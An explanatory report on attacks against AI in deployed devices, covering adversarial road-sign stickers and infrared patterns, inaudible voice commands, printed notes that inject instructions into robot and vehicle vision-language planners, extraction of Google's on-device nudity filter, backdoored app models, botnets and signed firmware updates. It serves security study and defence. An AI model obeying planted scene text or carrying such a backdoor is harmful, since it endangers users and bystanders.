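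The remaining two combinations worked in all three runs. Both hid the stop sign from the only car that could also read speed limits, and neither affected its reading of speed limits. The published transfer rates would not have predicted these results. The two methods that worked had rates of 18.9% and 46.1% in their original papers. The method with the best published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations here, although it had worked on an unnamed production car in its designers' tests.

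Wang and colleagues reported the results to all four manufacturers and agreed not to reveal which cars they had tested. They published a list of five models that includes one decoy. They don't know why one car was so much more vulnerable than the others. It may run an older type of model, or its maker may have tuned it to avoid false alarms.

Poor copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain the failures. None of the three methods had public code, so the researchers rebuilt them, and the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals or better on the research models. Each combination was tested only three times, though, and an attack that works 30% of the time would still fail all three runs about a third of the time, so "no effect" in one combination is weak evidence. But 84 failed runs in a row across 28 combinations make a substantial average success rate improbable.

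Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts every car sold by the five brands on the list, including the brand they did not test, and assumes that one car model represents a brand's whole range.

### Why a remembered sign is hard to hide

Part of the explanation lies outside the detector, in how cars store the signs they detect. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there, because they had stored its type and position and cleared the entry only after passing that spot. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection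 for about three seconds at most.

This design changes what an attacker has to achieve. If one brief correct reading is enough to store the sign, a sticker must mislead the detector at every moment when a reading could happen. Let $f$ be the chance that the sticker works at one moment and $m$ the number of separate moments before the car passes. If the moments are independent,

$$P(\text{sign stays hidden}) = f^{\,m}.$$

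If a sticker has a 90% chance of hiding a sign from the model at each of 10 moments, and the moments were independent, the chance that it hides the sign at all 10 would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The moments are not independent, since a sticker that works from 12 metres probably works from 11. If the sticker either worked at all 10 moments or failed at all 10, the chance would be 90%.

For an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, the same memory is a help. One wrong reading is enough:

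$$P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1 - (1-f)^m.$$

A fake that works only 10% of the time at each of 10 moments gets stored about 65% of the time.

Attacks are usually scored by their average success over all frames, which obscures this difference. Suppose a sticker meant to hide a sign never works on the far half of the approach and always works on the near half. It scores 50%, but it never hides the sign, because the car reads the sign early, stores it and displays it. If a fake sign had the same pattern of results, the car would always accept it.

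Wang and colleagues applied their formulas to earlier attacks, using photographs of printed signs and a range of road speeds. With white-box access, the success rate of one method for hiding stop signs fell from a frame average of 56.8% to 6.6%, and that of another fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The rate for a third hiding method fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, while fake signs made with a method from the same paper reached 87.6%. These rates were calculated for research detectors, without tests on a car.

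Memory can't fully explain why stickers failed on the rooftop. The one car that did not store signs also resisted every sticker, and the one car that failed to detect its stop sign did store them. Some stickers must have failed because they did not transfer to the cars' models.

The low test speed may also have made it easier for the cars to detect the signs. If storing a sign takes one second and the detector can read it from 30 metres, a car has about 13 chances to store it at 5 miles per hour and about two at 35. With a sticker that works 90% of the time, the formula gives a 25% chance of hiding the sign at the lower speed and 81% at the higher one. The researchers drove slowly for safety, and three of the four cars may need much less than a second to store a sign, but the 6.67% figure still shouldn't be treated as a measurement at road speed.

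### Fake signs and invisible light

Later work on production cars fits the prediction that making a detector see a fake sign is easier than hiding a real one. Ma and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures that detectors read as road signs but that people would take for graffiti or advertising. They tested two cars from leading brands, driving past the pictures ten times in each arrangement. In 97% of runs, a passenger in the back saw the dashboard show a 5 km/h speed limit or a "children crossing" sign that did not exist.

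The evidence from real cars covers only what the dashboard displayed. Ma and colleagues tested what a vehicle would do next in a simulator, where the pictures caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Whether a production car would brake depends on how its maker connects sign recognition to the controls. The disguise was also imperfect, since 21% of 121 people thought the picture showed a real sign and only 41% thought they might come across such a picture in daily life.

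Some patterns are invisible to people because they are made of infrared light, which a camera records if it has no infrared filter. Some car makers leave the filter out because it weakens the camera at night. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) shone infrared patterns onto road signs and made detectors miss a sign or mistake it for a specific other sign. All the patterns worked indoors, and between 80% and 100% worked outdoors in each of the five main scenarios. When the researchers drove past at up to 30 km/h, the detectors made the intended mistake in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on speed and scenario.

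Zimmer and colleagues used openly available models and test cameras, not a car maker's system. Light levels in their outdoor tests averaged about 1,000 lux, while Wang and colleagues measured 25,000 to 30,000 lux on their sunny rooftop. In simulations the patterns became less effective as the surroundings got brighter, so the results are mainly evidence about dusk, night and covered roads. At 30 km/h the pattern for hiding signs worked in 85.7% of frames, leaving the sign visible to the model in about one in seven. A car that stores the signs it detects might need only a few such frames to register one. Zimmer and colleagues informed Mercedes, Mobileye, Tesla, Sony and the camera sensor maker OnSemi.

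### Commands that the owner can't hear

Voice assistants are an older target. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists attacks on speech recognition going back to 2015, some that alter a recording and others that play sound through the air. Like a sticker on a sign, a sound played through the air has to work in physical conditions, so it must still mislead the model after passing through a loudspeaker, the echoes of a room and a microphone.

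Many of these studies never test a product. *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) ran every experiment offline, with public recordings and publicly available models. Its results therefore apply to the models rather than to phones, which add wake words, noise suppression and other processing that may stop an attack or make it easier.

*SUAD* (2025) is closer to field conditions because it reports tests on six smartphones. The researchers sent commands as ultrasound through solid material and activated the voice assistants in more than 89.8% of attempts. Imperfections in the microphone turn the ultrasound into a signal that the assistant can process. Unlike a model misled by a road sign, the speech model may transcribe its input correctly, so retraining it would do little good. The researchers' defence plays another inaudible signal that disrupts the hidden command without affecting ordinary speech,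 and it blocked more than 98% of such attacks in their tests.

### Text that a robot obeys

Some robots now plan their actions with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and an instruction and answers in words. Because such a model can read, an attacker may not need a strange pattern to mislead it. A written note can do so if the model treats words in the scene as instructions from its operator.

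Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked three models to plan where a robot arm should put the fruit. Each photograph included a printed note. Some notes looked like workplace labels, some gave a new sorting rule, some were presented as coming from an operator or a safety system, and some contradicted the command. The 5,670 trials included harmless notes as a control. The plans followed the misleading notes 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

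The researchers tested three models over the internet rather than on fielded devices, and no robot moved. The difference between the models is still informative, though all three are now old. A model almost never followed a note without mentioning it in its explanation, but it often mentioned a note and then ignored it. Reading the text and obeying it are separate behaviors, and a developer can work on reducing the second without losing the first.

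Such attacks can do more harm when they target vehicles. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs with written commands against research systems that use such models, none of them commercial products. In simulation, the signs succeeded in up to 95.5% of cases against a system that tracks objects from the air, up to 81.8% against a driving system and up to 72.8% against a system that chooses where a drone lands. In laboratory tests on a small real vehicle, the best result was at least 87%. A sign that told the car to go was often not enough. In two examples, the driving system ignored the sign and correctly stopped for pedestrians, and the attack worked only after the researchers optimised the sign's appearance as well as its words.

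Ordering the model to ignore all text isn't a good defense. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a robot arm whose user asked it to box up a toy rabbit, with a handwritten note nearby warning that the paint was wet. The unprotected model ignored the note and picked up the toy. In another test, a nearby artwork happened to contain the words "stop look around", and the same model raised a false alarm and refused a legitimate request. The researchers' filter handled both cases correctly, but two cases are too few to establish a success rate.

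Samarakoon and colleagues found the same tradeoff. They tried telling the model to disregard text in the scene, asking it in a separate query to check the plan, and covering the text before the model saw the picture. All three greatly reduced the success of the notes, but the researchers warn that such defences may impair any task in which the robot has to read a label, which covers most work in a warehouse or pharmacy.

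### Google's image filter

The clearest case on phones already in use is SafetyCore, the Android service that checks images for nudity. When it flags a picture, Google Messages blurs it and shows a warning. The model is on the phone because Google runs the check there, so that private pictures never leave the device.

Guyomard and colleagues copied that model from a Pixel 6 in 2025. Its weights were quantised, but they saw no significant difference between the original and the version they rebuilt from the file. The rebuilt model gave them white-box access, which they used to calculate tiny changes to three harmless pictures. When they sent the altered pictures to an Android phone, Google Messages blurred all three and warned of possible nudity.

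The researchers report that the same method can also make the filter let an explicit picture through. They published no example for ethical reasons, so readers have to rely on their statement for the missed detections, whereas the false alarms are documented in the product itself. There is little reason to doubt the statement, since the calculation is the same with the target reversed. Three examples are not enough to support their broader claim that an attacker can bypass the filter with any picture. They report no response from Google.

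The filter only blurs and warns, so one mistake does modest direct harm. Someone sees a picture that the phone should have blurred, or has to tap past a needless warning. The case is serious because every Android device with that version of SafetyCore has the same model. An altered picture that works on the researchers' phone should work on all the others, and the sender needs no access to any of them.

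### One exposed device, many targets

When every device runs an identical copy of a model, a model that resists attackers who have no copy may offer no protection against someone who owns one of the devices. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, tested this on small image-recognition models by giving the attacker one copy and measuring how often inputs made on it also misled the others.

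Adversarial training, which adds misleading inputs to the training data with their correct labels, had some effect when the attacker did not have the model. It stopped no attacks when the attacker had an identical copy, because the attacker searched the copy for mistakes the model still made, and every other device made the same mistakes. Adding randomness inside the model stopped at most 5.19% of attacks, and less than 1% when the attacker had ten attempts.

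VeilNN defends against misleading inputs by giving each device a slightly different model. It creates the variants from one trained model by adding redundant parts, splitting or merging layers, and making small random changes to the weights. Each variant does nearly the same job but makes somewhat different mistakes, so an input tuned to one is less likely to work on another. VeilNN stopped 49.19% of attempts on average across five types of attack, and 81.19% in the best case. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 3.29% on average. Training a separate model for every device also helped, but it stopped fewer attacks and would cost far more.

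Zhang and colleagues measured a 45.51% success rate against other devices for an attacker with one device's copy of the model. At that rate, an input would still mislead about 455,000 devices in a fleet of a million. The attacker can't easily tell which devices these are, and this matters more to someone with one particular target than to someone sending pictures to thousands of strangers.

Keeping the maker's unmodified model secret also becomes more important, because inputs made on it misled 80.03% of the variants. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might reconstruct that model by comparing copies from several devices, so they vary the layers as well as the weights. They tested none of this on a commercial fleet. Every device would need its own file, as it would with a separate watermark for each device, and the maker would have to check each variant for lost abilities that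 an average score would not reveal.

### Why nobody can fix these inputs one at a time

A model's mistake on a misleading picture comes from the combined effect of all its weights, so a programmer can't fix it by correcting one faulty line, as in an ordinary program. The maker can add the picture to the training data with the right label, and the new model may then get that picture right. But with 150,528 colour values to adjust, there are endless similar pictures that the training never included. Guyomard and colleagues also point out that correcting one example leaves the model open to countless variants from the same region.

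Making these inputs also takes less work than defending against them. Ma and colleagues needed 27 minutes to generate their pictures, and Zimmer and colleagues needed about four for an infrared pattern. The maker has to retrain the model, test it and deliver the update to the whole fleet. Guyomard and colleagues note that old pictures may stop working on the new version, but someone who can copy that version can make new ones.

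Adversarial training is the best-known measure that reduces the problem across many inputs at once. Against Zimmer and colleagues' infrared patterns, it cut the attack success rate from 95.16% to 62.89%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary signs. Other work has found larger losses, and the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit may vanish once an attacker has the model itself.

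A detector built for one type of attack can do better on that type. Zimmer and colleagues counted the shapes visible on a sign, because their attack patterns added many that ordinary signs lack. This cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera and to 25.3% in a moving vehicle, where they had to use a different threshold. An attacker who knew about the check would look for patterns with fewer shapes.

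A car could catch mistakes its camera makes by checking the sign it reads against a map, or its camera against radar. Few cars seem to do this for signs. Of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only the camera in their manuals and websites. A second source of information helps only if the maker decides well what the car does when the two disagree. Zimmer and colleagues point out that a car whose map shows a limit of 80 km/h and whose camera reads 20 will probably brake, which may be what the attacker wanted.

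Carmakers face a similar choice about whether the car should read a sign several times before storing it. If a fake sign works 10% of the time at each of 10 independent moments, the car accepts it 65% of the time when one reading is enough, but only 7% of the time when it needs three. The stricter rule also makes the car miss more real signs. If a sticker hides a stop sign 90% of the time at each moment, requiring three readings raises the chance that the car misses the sign from 35% to 93%. The maker has to decide which mistake is worse for each type of sign, and missing a real stop sign is usually worse than accepting a fake one. Requiring repeated readings gives little protection against patterns that work in nearly every frame. In one of Zimmer and colleagues' recordings from a moving vehicle, only one frame in 163 failed to show the false sign.

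People are the remaining check, and they do well when the trick is visible. A driver can see that a panda on a billboard isn't a speed limit, and a warehouse worker can see that somebody has left an odd note on the table. Drivers can't see an infrared pattern on a stop sign, but they still see an ordinary stop sign, which is enough if they are watching the road and not the dashboard. A phone's owner can't hear an inaudible command, so the phone has to ask for confirmation before it does anything with serious consequences, such as sending money or unlocking a door. Confirmation works for rare actions, but people who have to approve every action soon approve without looking, and when a car is approaching a junction there is no time to ask the driver.

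## Firmware and models altered on the device

An attacker who can run code on a device, or write to its storage, can change its software, including the firmware that starts it and the model's weights. The main defence is secure boot, in which the device checks the signature of each piece of software before running it at start-up. Secure boot protects a modern phone's operating system well, but the checks often don't cover the model or the code that prepares its inputs.

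### From the chip to the operating system

The checks have to start from something nobody can alter, called the root of trust. In most designs, this is a small program in the processor's read-only memory and the maker's public key, or a hash of it, which the factory writes permanently into the chip.

When the device powers on, the processor first runs the built-in program. This program loads the first piece of software from ordinary storage, computes its hash and uses the public key to check the maker's signature. If the signature is invalid, the device refuses to start or offers only a repair mode. If it is valid, the processor runs the software, usually a bootloader, which loads the next program and checks it in the same way. A phone may have two or three bootloaders, one of which also checks the software for the trusted execution environment. The last one checks the kernel, the core of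 the operating system.

Each program checks the next, so one flaw early in the chain can defeat every later check. A flaw in the built-in program is the worst, because no update can change read-only memory and the chip stays vulnerable for life. Many devices also keep a version counter in hardware so that they can refuse old software even if its signature is valid.

The rest of the operating system is too large to hash in full every time a phone starts. Android divides it into blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes each one. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 128 hashes fit in one block, and that block gets a hash of its own. Repeating this produces a tree with a single hash at the top, and the maker signs only that one. A 4-gigabyte system has 1,048,576 blocks, and the number of blocks needed at each level of the tree falls quickly:

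$$1{,}048{,}576 \rightarrow 8{,}192 \rightarrow 64 \rightarrow 1$$

When the phone reads a block from storage, it needs at most four hashes, one at each level, to confirm that the block matches the signed value. If someone has altered a file in the system, including a model, the hashes don't match and the phone rejects the altered block.

Secure boot is light enough to run on very small devices. The microcontroller survey that Tsiatsikas and colleagues summarise lists it among the protections such chips can handle.

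### Where the checks stop

The hash tree covers an object detector and its inference engine if both are part of the operating system, but a model delivered inside an app depends on a weaker check.

Android checks an app's signature when it installs the app, and the signature covers the whole package, including the engine, the model and the code around them. The phone has a built-in key for the maker of its operating system, but not for each app developer. Developers create their own keys and include the public key in each package. A valid signature therefore shows that nobody has altered the package since it was signed, and that an update comes from the same signer as the installed version. The signature alone doesn't identify the signer. A stranger can alter a bank's app and sign the copy with their own key, and detecting such copies is largely left to the app store.

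Neither check covers a model that an app downloads after installation, so the app has to verify the file. If it doesn't, a typical inference engine will run any file in the right format. Apple's on-demand models also depend on the download service.

A signature on the model file does not cover the code and settings that prepare the model's input and handle its output, so someone can make a device fail without changing the model. A detector trained on upright pictures works badly if the app turns every picture upside down first. A camera that should raise an alarm when its model is 50% confident will miss most intruders if someone raises the threshold to 99%.

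### Two studies of tampered apps

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that attackers can tamper with both the model and the code around it. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) studied backdoors, hidden rules that make a model give the attacker's chosen answer when a particular object or sign appears and otherwise leave it working normally. One of their examples is a security camera that ignores any trespasser who is holding a certain object. Their method requires only the finished model file and a way to replace it with the altered version, whereas earlier backdoor methods required the attacker to train the model.

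Li and colleagues examined 116 Google Play apps that used AI models and found that an attacker could easily replace the model in 54 of them (47%). These included popular finance, medical and education apps, with models used for tasks such as face authentication and traffic sign detection. In separate tests on five well-known models, using pictures from 30 users, their backdoor worked 93.5% of the time. It added less than 2 milliseconds per picture and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1.4 percentage points.

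That small loss makes the change hard to notice. The altered model would make at most 14 more errors than the original on 1,000 ordinary pictures, which could easily be taken for the effect of quantisation. Li and colleagues note that existing methods for finding backdoors need either further training or a large set of test pictures, neither of which is available on a phone. The app would detect the change immediately if it compared the file's hash with that of the maker's original.

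A later study, *Beyond the Model* (Sang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), altered the code that prepares a model's input and left the model itself unchanged. It collected 517 Android apps with AI features, 320 of which used ML Kit, Google's ready-made toolkit for such features, and altered 261 of the 320 (81.56%). The altered apps still opened and ran, but in most of those picked at random for testing, the AI feature failed whatever the input. No check of the model file would have caught this, because the file was unchanged.

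Sang and colleagues could alter 81.56% of the apps in their study, but they tested the effects on only some of these. In both studies, the researchers altered their own copies of apps, so the percentages measure how many of the apps studied could be altered, not how many phones contain an altered app. Sang and colleagues assume that the attacker offers the altered app in an unofficial store and that people install it from there. Someone who gets the app from Google Play would be safe unless the altered version got in there too.

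### Genuine software with a weak password

Secure boot checks software as it loads, but it can't detect a weakness in genuine software that lets an attacker take over the device later. Attackers have used such weaknesses to build several large botnets, which are groups of infected devices controlled remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge.

The Mirai malware made the problem famous in 2016. It infected video recorders, cameras, routers and printers whose owners had never changed the factory password, by trying a list of 62 common combinations of user name and password. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports nearly 65,000 infections in the first 20 hours and a peak of 600,000. In September 2016 the infected devices flooded the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic a second. A month later an attack on Dyn,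 a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter.

Secure boot would not have helped, because the software that accepted the password was the maker's own. Mirai ran only in memory, so restarting the device removed it, but a device that still had its factory password could be infected again. Many owners had no reason to suspect an infection, and makers had no reliable way to tell them. Antonakakis and colleagues note that there is no public record of who owns such devices, and that the devices often have no screen.

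A variant of Mirai spread through a flaw in the system that Deutsche Telekom used to manage and update its home routers, causing an outage in November 2016. The company could still send automatic updates through the same system, so it repaired the routers quickly with little effort from customers.

Botnets have grown since the 2016 flood against Krebs. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026), four of them, Aisuru, KimWolf, JackSkid and Mossad, had infected more than three million devices by March 2026, including video recorders, cameras and routers. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits a second, nearly 50 times the size of the 2016 flood. Investigators seized domains and servers that the operators used to send commands. The announcement doesn't describe any repair to the infected devices, so any that haven't been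 fixed remain vulnerable to other attackers.

Kimwolf, the best documented of the four, had infected more than two million devices by January 2026, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Most were unofficial Android TV boxes, which are marketed for watching pirated television and had no discernible security. Home routers normally hide such boxes from the internet, but Kimwolf's operators reached them by abusing companies that rent out access to home internet connections. Krebs on Security also reported that the botnet broke into smaller pieces when dozens of those companies closed the gap, and that Canadian police arrested a 23-year-old man in May on suspicion of running it. The companies' fixes helped owners without any action on their part, but the boxes themselves are as vulnerable as before.

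Old weaknesses stay useful to attackers for a long time. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, August 2026) describes a new botnet built on Mirai's ten-year-old framework. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that routers and cameras drew that share of the targeted attacks on connected devices recorded by the security company Zscaler. The traffic Zscaler blocked still included attempts to use a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. These figures cover attempts that one company saw and don't show how many devices were infected, but attackers would presumably stop trying a flaw that old if it never worked.

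### Malware with a valid signature

A signature shows who approved the software, so it offers no protection if the maker, or someone inside its production process, adds malware before signing. The Hacker News (2026) reported in February that Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had found one example, a backdoor called Keenadu, in the firmware of Android tablets from several brands. Someone had added it while the manufacturers were building the firmware, so the infected files carried valid signatures. In several cases the malware arrived in an official update, and one infected version dated from August 2023.

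Kaspersky identified more than 13,700 infected tablets, according to InCyber (2026), and thought the suppliers might not have known about the infection. Even a tablet with a perfect secure boot chain would have started the infected firmware normally. Its owner could do little until the maker released a clean version, and would then have had to trust the same update system that may have delivered the malware.

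In another case, the manufacturer was the suspect. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million Android devices, mostly TV boxes. Google and its partners disrupted the botnet in late October. Google has "high confidence" that Videostrong, the Chinese manufacturer, built the backdoor deliberately and sold access to criminals, who used the devices for advertising fraud and to route strangers' traffic through owners' home connections. The backdoor was also found in karaoke machines, digital signs and telehealth devices.

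Google requires makers of certified Android devices to pass security tests. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Videostrong got past these tests by loading malicious software just after the owner first switched the device on, and that Google has since closed that gap.

According to The Hacker News' *Google Disrupts 1.3 Million-Device Android Botnet* (2026), the security company TrendAI counted 1,472,554 infected devices across 206 models between June and October, which it considers a minimum. The backdoor is still on the boxes, and owners can't remove it themselves. Google cut the boxes off from the servers that controlled them, so the backdoor can't receive commands unless someone rebuilds that connection. Google also expects that it cut criminals off from at least 10 million other devices they had infected by different routes.

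BadBox 2.0, an earlier network, was larger. Google said it included more than 10 million uncertified devices running the open-source version of Android, which lacks Google's protections. The company sued the network's unidentified operators in July 2025. According to the FBI's *Home Internet Connected Devices Facilitate Criminal Activity* (2025), the devices included streaming boxes, digital projectors, picture frames and entertainment systems for cars. Criminals had infected some before sale and others during set-up, when the owner had to download apps that contained a backdoor. The FBI advised people to consider disconnecting suspicious devices from their home networks but offered no way to clean them.

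Attackers can also take over a backdoor that someone else installed. Krebs on Security obtained a screenshot suggesting that Kimwolf's operators had broken into BadBox 2.0's control system. If so, they could have put their own malware on millions of boxes already infected by another group. The evidence is a screenshot from a former associate of the suspects, although Krebs traced several of the accounts it showed to companies and people linked to BadBox.

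### Unitree's robots

Few of the recorders and TV boxes in these botnets are likely to do much with AI, but robots made by the Chinese company Unitree do. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four Unitree models, the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The robots protected their wireless set-up with keys that were built into the software and shared between robots. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control, and an infected robot could in principle infect others nearby. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) gives no number of affected robots, but mentions that police in Nottinghamshire, England, were testing a Go2.

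The researchers had contacted Unitree in May, and the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Until then, owners could only keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn Bluetooth off. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who runs a robot security company, told IEEE Spectrum that owners would have to hack the robot to really secure it.

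Makris also warned that an intruder with full control could stop the robot from installing new firmware. An update would then fail on the robots that needed it most. This is a serious risk for any device that installs updates through its ordinary software.

New flaws in the G1 followed in August 2026. The researcher Olivier Laflamme gained full control of the robot wirelessly, partly because Unitree's servers did not check that an account owned a robot before releasing the key to its wireless connection. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that he tested the attack on two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far it would spread among many. Unitree handled this report much better than the last one, fixing the server within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The server fix protected every G1 at once, but the flaws in the robot's own software need a firmware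 update, which takes longer.

### Has anyone changed a model in the field?

An attacker can compromise a device without changing its AI model. An intruder on a hacked Unitree robot controls the camera, the motors and the network connection, but the model may still be the one that Unitree installed. Paganini quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could, among other things, replace a G1's image-recognition models, add a backdoor to them or switch off collision detection. Laflamme doesn't report an actual case.

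None of the field incidents described above, from Mirai to the Unitree flaws, is known to have involved an altered model. No altered model was reported in the cases of the stolen Flock camera, the opened Tesla computer or the South Korean Full Self-Driving unlocks either. The evidence that someone can change a deployed model comes from laboratory studies such as DeepPayload.

Money probably explains much of this. The operators of XCPE could install apps, run commands and capture the screen, which would normally be enough to replace a model. They sold the boxes' internet connections instead, because people pay for those. An attacker who persuades someone to install an altered banking app will usually earn more from the victim's password than from the app's face detector.

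An intruder with full control of a device rarely needs to alter the model. To hide a burglar from a security camera, they can delete the alert, replay old video or switch the detector off. Changing the model makes more sense for someone who expects to lose access and wants the effect to last. An altered model in storage that secure boot doesn't cover would survive a restart, unlike the Mirai malware, which a restart removed.

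Altered models are also harder to find than botnets. Investigators notice botnets because infected devices send unusual traffic, but a backdoored model sends none and makes its mistakes only when a particular object is in view. To the owner, each mistake looks like an ordinary error. To find the change, someone has to copy the model and compare its hash with the original's, which makers seldom publish. Altered copies on a million devices would probably still have been noticed, so the lack of known cases is good evidence that criminals are not doing this on a large scale. It is weak evidence that no one has altered the model on a single camera or car they had a particular reason to target.

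### Locked devices and their owners

Makers that enforce secure boot often lock their devices to run only software they have signed. The lock prevents a thief, a reseller or a repair shop from installing altered firmware, and makes it harder for an intruder to keep access after a restart. It also prevents owners from changing the software on their devices.

How well the lock protects the owner depends on the maker. On a locked TV box from a manufacturer like Videostrong, the signature check would stop the owner from removing the maker's backdoor. A lock also becomes a liability when the maker stops sending updates. Antonakakis and colleagues warn that this can leave hundreds of thousands of working devices without support, and that the risk to everyone else on the internet grows until people disconnect them. Mirai's attacks used cameras that the victims did not own, so an owner's inability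 to repair a device harms other people too.

Independent inspection can uncover malware and security flaws in devices. Krebs reports that the security company Synthient and the Motion Picture Association, which represents the Hollywood studios, bought popular TV boxes and took them apart. According to Krebs, Synthient found Videostrong's malware in a box sold under another brand. Outside researchers also found the security flaws in Unitree's robots. A lock that prevented outsiders from reading a device's software would have made this work harder and left the flaws in place for anyone who found them by other means.

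Locks are easiest to justify where altered software can quickly hurt other people. A G1 robot weighs about 90 pounds, and a car weighs far more. An owner who replaces a car's pedestrian detector with a faster but less accurate one endangers people on the road who had no say in the decision. Keeping models secret is a weaker reason for locks, because researchers could already use their own phones to run the models in most of the popular Android apps they tested.

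Some makers let owners decide whether to allow changes. Google's Pixel phones let the owner unlock the bootloader. Unlocking erases the phone's data, which protects the contents if the phone is stolen, and the phone then shows a warning at every start. The owner can also install their own key and lock the phone again, so that secure boot still works and accepts software signed with that key. Allowing unlocking weakens protection somewhat, since a scammer may talk someone into it, and some banking apps refuse to run on unlocked phones. Makers of cars and robots could let owners check the software without letting them change it. If a maker published the hash of every firmware version and model, an owner or an independent garage could confirm that a model is genuine without seeing its weights. They would have to read the storage directly or get the hash from protected hardware, because a compromised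 operating system could report a false one.

Unlocking devices would not clean up a botnet by itself. Few owners of the million-odd XCPE boxes would install new firmware even if they could, and Deutsche Telekom's automatic repair worked because customers had to do so little. Owner control mostly helps organisations with technical staff, such as a university or police force that can't wait for the maker to fix a known flaw in its robot. The best time to lift the lock for them is when the maker ends support, because no official repairs will come after that.

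## How a signed update chain works

Most flaws in deployed devices, like those in Unitree's robots, can't be fixed without a firmware update, so the update system is the maker's main repair tool. It is also the fastest way to put bad software on a whole fleet, as happened to the tablets that received malware in official updates. A signed update chain is the series of checks, from the maker's build server to the running device, that should let the maker's fixes through and block everything else.

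Suppose a company's roadside cameras run version 7 of its firmware, and the company wants to send them version 8, which fixes a flaw in the network code and includes a better object detector.

### From source code to a signed manifest

The build server takes in the company's source code, third-party libraries, and the trained detector. It compiles the code and packs everything into an image, a single file with the complete contents of the camera's system storage. The company tests each image on its own cameras and rejects any that fail.

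The company then computes the image's hash and puts it in a manifest with the image's size, the version number and the type of camera it suits. It signs only the manifest, which is enough because any change to the image would show up when the camera compares hashes.

Next the company copies the files to download servers, which other firms often run. The cameras don't have to trust those servers. If the author of an update signs it, a break-in at a download server can at worst block updates, as Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, a draft internet standard for small devices. The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, requires its checks to work over an unencrypted connection. Signatures and hashes don't keep an image's contents secret, though, so anyone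 who downloads an unencrypted image can copy the detector out of it.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A camera that checks only the signature and the hash will reject a forged update. But an attacker who controls the camera's network connection or one of the download servers may not need to forge one, because they can collect every release the company has signed and choose which one the camera receives.

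The attacker can offer the camera version 5, which has a flaw they know how to use. Installing an old, validly signed version to bring back a fixed flaw is called a rollback attack. The attacker can also answer every request with the files for version 7, so that the camera never learns that version 8 exists. The Update Framework's *Security*, a list of known attacks on update systems, calls this an indefinite freeze attack.

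If a release has several files, the attacker can combine the new detector with the old code that prepares its pictures. Both files are genuine, but a detector that expects pictures 640 pixels wide will make many more mistakes if it gets them 320 wide. The attacker can also send a camera a genuine update image made for another type of camera, and it may not start.

Someone who has broken into the build server doesn't need any of these tricks, because the company will sign the altered image for them.

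### Four roles with separate keys

Work on The Update Framework began in 2009, after Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel found security flaws in all the popular package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux computers. The framework divides the power to approve an update among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own file, so someone who steals one role's keys can do only part of what an attack requires.

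The targets role signs the list of files in a release, with their hashes and sizes. The camera requests a specific file and compares what arrives with that file's entry in the list, so an attacker can't substitute their own file or a genuine file meant for another camera. The targets role can also delegate part of its authority to other keys, so a supplier could sign only the detector files.

When several parties sign lists, an attacker can pair an old list with a new one. The snapshot role prevents this by signing a file that records the current version number of every list. The camera rejects any list with a different number, so it accepts the new detector only with the code the company released alongside it.

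The timestamp role limits freezing. It signs a small file containing the hash of the current snapshot file. An automatic process signs a new copy at short intervals, even when nothing has changed, and each copy soon expires. If copies last 24 hours, an attacker who keeps replaying an old one can hide version 8 for a day at most. After that, the camera can detect that the copy has expired and report the problem, though it still can't install version 8 while the attacker blocks the connection.

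The root role signs the list of keys that the other roles may use, and each camera leaves the factory with a trusted copy. If a key is stolen, the company can limit the damage by signing a new list without it. Root keys therefore need the strongest protection, and The Update Framework recommends keeping them offline. The timestamp key has to be on a connected server. A thief who steals it can prolong a freeze until the snapshot file expires, but can't approve new software. The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* gives this risk as one reason to keep the timestamp and snapshot files separate, which lets the snapshot key stay offline.

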